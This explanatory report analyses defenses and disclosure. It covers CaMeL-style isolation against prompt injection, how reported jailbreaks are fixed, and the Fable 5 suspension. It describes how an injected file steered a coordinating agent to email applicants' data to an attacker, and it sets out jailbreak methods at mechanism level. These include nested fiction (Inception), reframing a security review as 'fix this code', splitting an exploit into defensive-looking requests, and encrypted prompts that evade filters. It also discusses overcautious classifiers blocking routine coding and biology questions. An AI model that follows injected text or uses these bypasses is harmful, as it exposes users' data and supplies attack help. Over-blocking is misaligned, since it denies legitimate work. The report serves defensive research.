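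CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the format in advance. Stronger models do this better. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a set of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

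Better planning can't stop the policies from blocking some legitimate tasks. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the payment details come from an untrusted file, just as they would in an attack, so a strict policy blocks the legitimate payment too. Asking the user to approve each payment would let the agent complete the task, but Willison warns that people who see constant requests for approval start agreeing to everything.

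Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose plan can mark certain outside data as acceptable for a sensitive action before the agent reads any of it. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same file.

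### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because each click normally depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for everything the agent might encounter. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

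Attackers could exploit those branches. A plan for browsing the web usually includes closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter dropped the untrusted tag when a program inserted an outside value into longer text, which programs often do. They wrote Randori's interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that its tracking has no such gaps.

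Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap that appears when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injection, and the coordinator put the summary into its instructions to a third agent. That agent's planning model treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, including the injected text, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The attack worked even though each agent followed its own plan.

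The proposed remedy makes agents pass instructions and outside data to each other separately, with an interpreter enforcing the split. In 949 fixed attack cases per model, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with the remedy. The test was easy, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without added defenses. The stronger evidence is that the remedy blocks this route however the injection is worded. The remedy reduced the share of professional tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

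## How often reported jailbreaks are fixed: the Inception case

CaMeL protects a user from instructions planted by outsiders, but it doesn't stop a user who wants something harmful. Against jailbreaks, developers still rely mostly on training and filters, so they have to learn about new techniques and respond to them. How often they succeed is unclear, because no public register appears to track jailbreak reports from first warning to confirmed fix. The evidence consists of individual cases and a few studies that retested known jailbreaks.

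Even with a register, people would disagree about what counts as fixed. A developer can block one prompt while the same technique still works when reworded. Blocking the technique is harder, because rewordings have to fail too. Either fix can also stop working when the developer releases a new model or changes its filters. So a researcher can truthfully say that a jailbreak works a year after the company closed the report in good faith.

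### One jailbreak, eight services

In the Inception jailbreak, the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then sets up a second scenario inside the first, in which the AI behaves as if it had no safety rules. As the conversation continues inside the second scenario, the model may answer requests it would normally refuse.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It credits the security researcher David Kuszmar with discovering the first jailbreak. The second, reported by Jacob Liddle, worked on every service except Meta AI. The attacker asks the model how it should *not* answer a request, then alternates between ordinary questions and forbidden ones.

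Nearly identical wording worked on every service, so the CERT Coordination Center called the weakness systemic. It rated both jailbreaks low in severity on their own. But it warned that a determined attacker could use them to get instructions on drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware, and that using a legitimate service could help hide the attacker's activity.

The center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, so most of the companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The notice describes how each jailbreak works but doesn't include the prompts.

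The notice's entries for individual companies don't support its claim that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Six of the seven entries contain no statement and list the company's status as unknown, and Microsoft, which runs Copilot, has no entry.

Only DeepSeek's entry in the notice contains a statement. In it, DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its model's security, but didn't mention a fix. It also said that the model had invented, not leaked, the "internal parameters" and system prompt in the reported example. The entry marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, although the notice lists it among the affected services.

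The notice doesn't show which services changed, what the companies did or whether anyone tried the jailbreak again afterwards, so it isn't enough to establish that eight companies fixed Inception, or that even one did. Some companies may have described their changes privately. DeepSeek's reply shows another difficulty in counting fixes, because a company that considers jailbreaks a general limitation of its models may see no particular bug to repair.

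### The same prompts in late 2026

Inception came up again in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a short Greek news item from December 5 that relays the researcher's complaints about the company. Working with people from the CERT Coordination Center, the researcher had found seven jailbreaks. Between them, the jailbreaks got language models to provide recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

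A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the researcher tried Inception on Claude again, and the same prompts still worked. The researcher argues that even the most basic blocklist should have stopped them, and says that Anthropic has not answered emails about the problem.

iGuRu.gr writes that the researcher described the jailbreaks in July, but Anthropic had received the CERT Coordination Center's report in March 2025. July probably refers to a 2026 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which the news item links to, and not to the original report. If so, the retest came about 20 months after Anthropic first heard of Inception. It is unclear when Anthropic marked the report resolved, so the 20 months can't be treated as how long a fix lasted.

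There are several possible explanations. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything. It may have blocked the prompts with a filter that it later replaced, or trained an earlier model to refuse them without carrying that training over to later models. The original fix may also have been partial. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail in one conversation and succeed in the next. A company that tests it only a few times could wrongly conclude that it has fixed the problem.

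A fix could plausibly be lost in a later model, because corrections don't automatically carry over to a newly trained model. The developer has to include the relevant examples in its training again. Later training for other purposes can also weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless examples made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

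Anthropic may also have given Inception a low priority. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they may not be meant to block questions about Molotov cocktails or methamphetamine. Advice on enriching uranium would be a more serious failure, but the examples come from the researcher's tests of several models, and Claude may not have answered all of the questions.

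The retest is one person's account, with no published success rate. It is still useful evidence because it reused identical prompts, which made it a very easy test for the company to pass. The researcher is right that a rule matching the exact text, like the one for EICAR's test file, would have been enough. Developers may not bother with such a rule because it is trivial to evade. But if the account is accurate, in November 2026 Claude lacked even this protection against a jailbreak that Anthropic had listed as resolved.

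### How long public jailbreaks last

The CERT Coordination Center's notice did not make Kuszmar's prompts widely available, but people have posted many other jailbreak prompts online. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 that appeared on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted similar prompts into 131 groups and chose 55 from 11 of the main groups. They tested each one with 390 forbidden questions, five times per question, on six language models.

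Shen and colleagues singled out the most successful jailbreak prompts, including five that worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. A public jailbreak can therefore remain effective for at least eight months, but this isn't a typical lifetime, because the prompts were chosen for their success.

After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts fell below 10%. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, so the reason for the drop is uncertain. The most effective prompt still worked about 48% of the time, and about 86% of the time after the researchers changed a tenth of its words. The update had therefore weakened that wording much more than the technique.

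Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts and kept improving them over more than 100 days. These were outsiders, not researchers testing their own defense, so this is some of the best evidence that ordinary users of jailbreaks also produce variants. It doesn't show how often these users were responding to a particular fix, because people also revise prompts to make them work better or on more subjects.

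In another study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou directly compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions. They asked each question plainly and then with AIM, a well-known jailbreak that uses a fictional story to make the model play an amoral chatbot. The table gives the share of questions the models answered.

| Model | Plain question, March | Plain question, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
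|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

In three months, GPT-4 became much more resistant to AIM while GPT-3.5 hardly changed, although the same company ran both. Someone whose jailbreak stopped working on GPT-4 could have switched to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also answered more of the plain questions in June than in March, by six in 100. That difference could be chance, but an update doesn't always make a model safer.

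Two years later, the general idea behind AIM still worked. In early 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested 17 chatbots and writing tools as the public uses them, including any filters around the models. Each of the 17 was vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks. Storytelling was among the most effective single-message methods. "Do Anything Now", a famous role-play prompt from the first months of ChatGPT, had become less effective.

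Palo Alto Networks also tried a technique that Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had published in November 2023 for extracting a model's training data. They had found that when a user asked ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly, it would eventually stop and might then reproduce passages it had memorized in training. Most of the 17 products resisted this in 2025, but one did not. Nasr and colleagues had distinguished patching an exploit from fixing the vulnerability behind it. A developer can easily block requests for endless repetition, but the model will still have memorized the passages, and another method may extract them.

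In May 2025, a month after the notice about Inception, researchers at Ben-Gurion University reported a similar delay. A jailbreak known for more than seven months still worked on many leading chatbots, according to Futurism. Abdullahi (2025), in *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’*, describes the companies' response as weak. The Guardian reported that several hadn't replied to the researchers' warning and that others considered jailbreaks outside the scope of their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. If a company has no channel for reporting jailbreaks, one may go unfixed only because nobody responsible for the model saw the report.

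These studies don't show how often reported jailbreaks are fixed, because they cover different products and mostly start from jailbreaks that were famous or unusually effective. An old jailbreak that still works is also more newsworthy than one that has stopped working. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that many specific prompts stop working within a year. Fictional framing, by contrast, appears in AIM in 2023, in the storytelling attacks of early 2025 and in Inception, which the researcher says was still working on Claude in late 2026. Developers can't block fictional framing outright, because their customers also use these models to write fiction.

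Developers could check whether jailbreaks marked as resolved have come back by saving every reported jailbreak and rerunning it before each release, as software companies do with old bugs. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Trying each one on 100 questions would take 140,500 attempts, fewer than Anthropic recorded in testing the latest version of its filters. A static test like this can't measure resistance to new variants.

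### A leak that closed and an encrypted attack

In August 2026 Willison described an attack that did stop working after researchers reported it. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the companies that run them hide the raw reasoning. Their interfaces can return it as an encrypted block, which a developer's program can't read but can send back later to continue the conversation.

The researchers discovered that all the models in a family used the same encryption key. They could therefore send an encrypted block of reasoning from a stronger model to the weakest one and get that model to copy out the reasoning in plain text. The stronger model's resistance to jailbreaks didn't matter, because the attack didn't require it to reveal anything.

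Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest target because its interface lets developers write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature that Andriushchenko and colleagues had exploited in 2024. Anthropic removed the feature from its 4.6 models but not from Haiku 4.5, so an older model that remained on sale could expose the reasoning of newer ones.

After all the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers found that the same attacks no longer worked. This is better evidence of a fix than the notice about Inception, because the people who knew the attack tried it again. It doesn't show how broad the fix was. Another wording might still work if a company only taught its weaker models to refuse the request. Giving each model its own key, or stopping models from accepting one another's blocks, would have closed this route whatever the attacker wrote.

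The same month, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) described an attack that has no such simple fix. Cryptographic Context Injection keeps malicious instructions encrypted until they are inside an execution environment that the system trusts, so a filter that checks the incoming prompt receives only the encrypted version.

The attack resembles the letter-substitution cipher that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues had used against Grok and Gemini ten months earlier, but the methods differ, so the new attack doesn't prove that either company failed to fix the earlier vulnerability. Teaching the filter to decode one cipher would stop people who copied that attack, but an attacker could then try another cipher. Checking the instructions again after decryption would cover more variants, if the check receives everything the model receives.

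## Claude Fable 5: one reported jailbreak, a suspended model and a new classifier

Companies rarely publish what they changed after someone reported a jailbreak, which is why the Inception case is so hard to settle, but Anthropic did so for Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict the model three days after its release, and Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. The company has since published the dates and a success rate for the fix, and acknowledged its drawbacks for users.

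### From release to suspension

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

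That public version, Fable 5, relied heavily on classifiers like the ones Anthropic had built against weapons questions. When the classifiers flagged a request about hacking or biology, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and more than 1,000 hours of deliberate attacks produced a handful of jailbreaks. Anthropic said none was universal, according to CyberScoop.

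| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| By June 12 | A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claims on X to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| June 12 | The US government, now aware of the Amazon report, imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
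| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| August 7 | Anthropic loosens Fable 5's biology safeguards |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity safeguards |

The export controls barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news analysis from July, calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

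### "Fix this code"

The most detailed public account of the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they then asked it to fix the code. They took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes.

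The rewording worked because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Both requests required the same skill, but the safeguards stopped only the one that mentioned security.

Accounts differ on how far the researchers got. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Moussouris mentions only scripts that test patches. The exploit code and the test scripts could be the same thing, because a common way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw it is meant to fix. *Fable's Return and Fallout* makes the result sound much worse, describing it as information about how to conduct a cyberattack.

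### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government has explained little of its case publicly. According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security without detailing the concern, and in the first hours the company had received only verbal evidence. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working on standards for security assessments. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision at all. The government may have had good reasons that it kept secret, but outsiders can't assess them.

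Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment seems at odds with the order, though a strong safeguard can still have a gap, and the public learned of the assessment from Anthropic, the company being tested.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. It checked this by giving the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

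That is convincing evidence about the flaws in the report, which Anthropic described as minor and relatively simple. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a problem that every model can solve doesn't separate a strong model from a weak one. The security risk depends on whether the same request, made about a large and carefully checked program, would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic hasn't published a test of that.

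Anthropic also described the behavior as routine defensive work. In July it published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Debugging and fixing simple or known flaws count as harmless. Finding flaws that other models can also find is borderline, and the classifiers often block it as a precaution. They are meant to block exploit development. By this list, most of the reported behavior was harmless or borderline, but the one exploit demonstration, if it really was an exploit, was neither.

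Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, so she thought the model had done exactly what it should. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software, and that attackers would still have open-weight and foreign models, which US export controls can't reach. She had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when an international export-control agreement added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered sharing information about vulnerabilities. She spent years helping to renegotiate those rules.

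Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter shows how widely the profession shared her view of the policy, but it doesn't confirm her account of the report, because she said her colleagues hadn't read the report. Her point about other models also depends on how far ahead Fable 5 is. If it can find flaws the others miss, an attacker gains something from getting past its safeguards.

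### What the new classifier does

By June 30, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the behavior in the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic itself names both the attack and the defense built from it, and such clear evidence that a defender reused an attack is rare.

Anthropic hasn't described the training data for the June classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does describe the data for the cybersecurity classifiers in the next model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic started with harmful exchanges about hacking, altered them to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most, then kept adding new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Anthropic may have used a similar process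 for the June classifier, with the Amazon prompts as the jailbreak to imitate.

Anthropic added the classifier to a system that was already cautious. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifier will unlock only harmless requests. Before the Amazon report appeared, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, and it says the reported jailbreak fell within that margin.

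### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It hasn't published the number of cases, how much the wording and the code varied, or whether any of the test prompts were also in the training data. A "case" could be one request or the whole series of manual steps.

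The number of cases matters. A filter that missed one attempt in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of stopping 300 independent attempts in a row:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So even a perfect score on a few dozen prompts would only weakly support a claim of 99%. Anthropic may well have tested thousands, since it can generate them automatically.

A larger gap is that this test, like any static test, covers only people who copy the known attack. Someone who understands why the technique worked would look for another ordinary programming task that also requires the model to understand a flaw. There are many such tasks, and the figure doesn't measure how often they get through. Google had found that testing with saved attacks overstated how well its retrained Gemini would resist new ones.

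The notice that Fable 5 shows when it blocks a request also gives attackers some help. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues needed only this kind of feedback. In a June post from its developer account, quoted by Willison, Anthropic conceded that "visible safeguards can be probed". It was explaining why it had at first hidden a different Fable 5 filter, on requests about building AI models, but it had decided to make that one visible too. The notice is probably worth the risk, because users can't judge an answer properly if they don't know that it comes from a weaker model.

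### The cost to ordinary programmers

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no rate. User complaints can't be used to estimate the rate, because they began before the classifier existed. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story from June 12, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, an IBM security researcher, who found that Fable 5 wouldn't even read a blog post if it touched on security. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to move a user to the weaker model.

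Even an accurate filter on requests to fix code will block mostly innocent people, because nearly everyone who makes these requests is innocent. Suppose a service receives a million such requests, 100 of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. It would block 99 requests from attackers and about 10,000 from everyone else. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would remain with any plausible ones.

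After the model returned, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that her warning had come true. She argued that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most of the organizations that need help with it will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other US companies to make their filters oversensitive to avoid export controls of their own.

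She was right about the downside, which Anthropic admits. Her earlier claim that the behavior couldn't meaningfully be fixed is harder to judge. If the 99% figure is accurate, Anthropic did block the technique, but the block may accomplish very little. A flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. For the code in the Amazon report, the classifier mainly changes which model does the work. It would offer much more protection only where Fable 5 can find something that Opus 4.8 can't, and those are also the cases where defenders lose the most by getting the weaker model.

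### Looser rules in August and September

Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards first. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model without waiting for a more precise filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and quotes one observer's remark that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

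Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company fixed the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on data generated from the new version. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

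The cybersecurity rules changed on September 1 with the release of Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model may look for vulnerabilities in software but may not develop exploits for them. The permission covers source code, which defenders usually have. It doesn't cover compiled programs, the form customers receive, because people searching those are more likely to be attackers. Requests for penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, also still go to a weaker model.

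Anthropic expects users of its programming tool to run into the cybersecurity safeguards about 60% less often per session than they did with Fable 5. Part of this reduction comes from the new permission rather than a more accurate classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributes. It is also unclear whether the baseline is Fable 5 at launch or the stricter version that returned in July. If it is the July version, some of the reduction only reverses restrictions that Anthropic added because of the Amazon report.

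Anthropic's capability tests fit the new dividing line. With safeguards off, the underlying model found a flaw in 78.7% of trials on a set of open-source projects, compared with 79.4% for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. The underlying model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. On these tests, then, the underlying model was much better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws but only about as good at finding them. However, the open-source projects had known crashes, so the first test may not measure skill at finding the most obscure flaws.

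In June, Fable 5 refused a request to review code for security issues. Under the September rules, the same request should normally go through. Within three months of the suspension, Anthropic had decided to allow most of what the jailbreak had unlocked, so it is impossible to know how long the June classifier would have withstood attacks.

### Jailbreak claims and tests

In Fable 5's first days, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed that prompts involving several AI agents had drawn out useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. The claim remains disputed. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. The screenshots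 can't settle the dispute unless an expert assesses the answers, and the system prompt doesn't help because Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. Schneier (2026) nonetheless presented the bypass as fact later that month in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

Fable 5 can be made to give harmful answers, and the red-team study described earlier recorded 620 of them. The dispute is about whether anyone has got it to do serious hacking. On June 30 Anthropic said that every jailbreak reported so far was minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. That does not necessarily rule out a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal and also easy to find and use, so a universal one that its discoverer kept confidential could get a lower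 rating.

The tests of Fable 5.1 are more informative because the attackers could adapt. Anthropic gave an AI attacker up to 400 calls to the model for each task, told it whenever the safeguards blocked a request, and let it go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Two outside companies also tested Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's attacking program got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions, and 10a Labs got nothing usable as a weapon from more than 6,700 prompts.

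Testers at a third company, Trajectory Labs, came closest to repeating the June episode. They spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic rejected one because the model had only found and patched the flaw, which the rules now allowed. In the other ten, the testers divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, including requests for fixes and tests of those fixes. None of these requests showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. The safeguards blocked other requests that did state the goal.

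Six of those ten attempts produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a weaker model, which in three cases assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, on the well-known Log4Shell flaw from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote several components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well by themselves, but it doesn't report testing this.

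## What software vulnerability disclosure shows about publishing attacks

The outside testers of Fable 5.1 worked with software flaws that anyone can look up. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, an exploit is code that uses it, and a patch is the vendor's fix. Computer security researchers have long argued about whether to publish vulnerabilities, and they have much better data than people debating whether to publish jailbreaks. Public databases give most published vulnerabilities a number and a disclosure date, so researchers can count the attacks on each one before and after that date.

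### Attacks before and after disclosure

In a zero-day attack, someone exploits a vulnerability before it becomes public. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied these attacks in 2012, using data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They listed the malicious files that exploited each known vulnerability, then searched Symantec's download records for the first appearance of each file. They identified a zero-day attack when a file appeared before the vulnerability's disclosure date (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2013, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*).

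Bilge and Dumitras found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of them not previously known as zero-days. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Some of the new files were probably repackaged old exploits, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this could account for such a large rise. They think other malware writers copied exploits that had already proved effective.

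The figure of 100,000 is the top of the range, and it doesn't reflect the effect of publication alone, because disclosure often brings a patch and new antivirus signatures at about the same time. Attackers were already exploiting all 18 vulnerabilities before disclosure, so these cases are a poor guide to flaws that only an honest researcher has found. Still, secrecy clearly kept the number of attacks down, though it left the few victims without a patch or a signature for most of a year.

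Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, recorded the traffic to 14 honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers, during nine weeks spread over 2002 and 2003. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to pick out. The researchers matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities.

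Publishing a vulnerability without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with keeping it secret. Releasing a patch for a published vulnerability reduced attacks by 0.48, and publishing a vulnerability together with its patch added 0.25. These estimates are uncertain because only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities drew any attacks. In a regression on the same data, publication added only 0.11, and patches increased attacks by 0.17 instead of reducing them. When the researchers also adjusted for the time since publication and patching, patches for known vulnerabilities again reduced attacks.

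A patch could plausibly work in either direction. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker who earns:

$$\text{profit} = \rho\,k\,n\,(1-\theta) - C_0 - c\,k$$

The attacker launches k attacks on randomly chosen computers, and each success is worth ρ. A share n of all computers have the vulnerability, and a share θ of those have installed the patch. Getting a working exploit costs C₀, and each attack costs c. Publication lowers C₀. A patch also lowers C₀ immediately, because attackers can use it to find the flaw, but it raises θ only as fast as users install it. In the honeypot data, the first attack came on average 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one.

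Later research also found that more detail helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared fully disclosed vulnerabilities with ones disclosed only in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. Demonstration code can be especially useful to attackers because they can copy it. SC Media described a six-month honeypot experiment by the security company Trustwave, in which attackers were exploiting one high-profile vulnerability six days after somebody posted such code. However, a single case can't show what would have happened without the code.

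### Whether publicity speeds up patches

These studies measure the number of attacks, not the damage they did. Publication could increase attacks and still reduce total harm if it leads vendors to fix flaws they would otherwise have left alone.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that public disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a vulnerability was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of patching a given vulnerability each day, half of its vulnerabilities would remain unpatched after 69 days. With a 2.5% chance, it would reach that point after 27 days.

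The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's data on how long vulnerabilities went unpatched. The raw curves didn't support the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster, but they can be misleading because the flaws that people publish immediately may differ in severity and vendor from those they report privately. The 2010 study is the better guide because it tried to adjust for such differences, though it could adjust only for those that somebody had recorded.

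### Project Zero's deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has tested the idea for more than a decade. Its researchers had previously let vendors decide when to publish flaws. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took over six months, and some never came. So the team began giving vendors 90 days, after which it would publish the flaw whether or not a patch existed.

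The team has changed the details several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | A vendor with a patch almost ready can get 14 more days |
| 2020 | In a trial, the team publishes on day 90 by default, even if the patch came earlier |
| 2021 | A vendor that patches within 90 days gets 30 more days for users to install the patch |
| July 2025 | The team announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw |
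| November 2026 | The team publishes 90 days after the report, with no added time |
| February 2027 | The limit falls to 60 days |
| January 2028 | The limit falls to 30 days |

Vendors have mostly met the deadline. Google (2015) reported that 85% of the first 154 fixed bugs were fixed within 90 days. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 without an available patch. Schoen (2022) calculated that the average fix took 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 and 52 days for bugs reported in 2021. From 2019 to 2021, Linux averaged 25 days and Microsoft 83, partly because Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month.

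This record has no proper control group. Schoen warns that the yearly numbers are small and that the team's choice of targets could have affected the averages. Vendors may also prioritize Project Zero's reports because they know the team will publish, and delay work on other people's reports. The best evidence for deadlines is the contrast with the earlier decade, when many fixes took more than twice as long as the deadline now allows.

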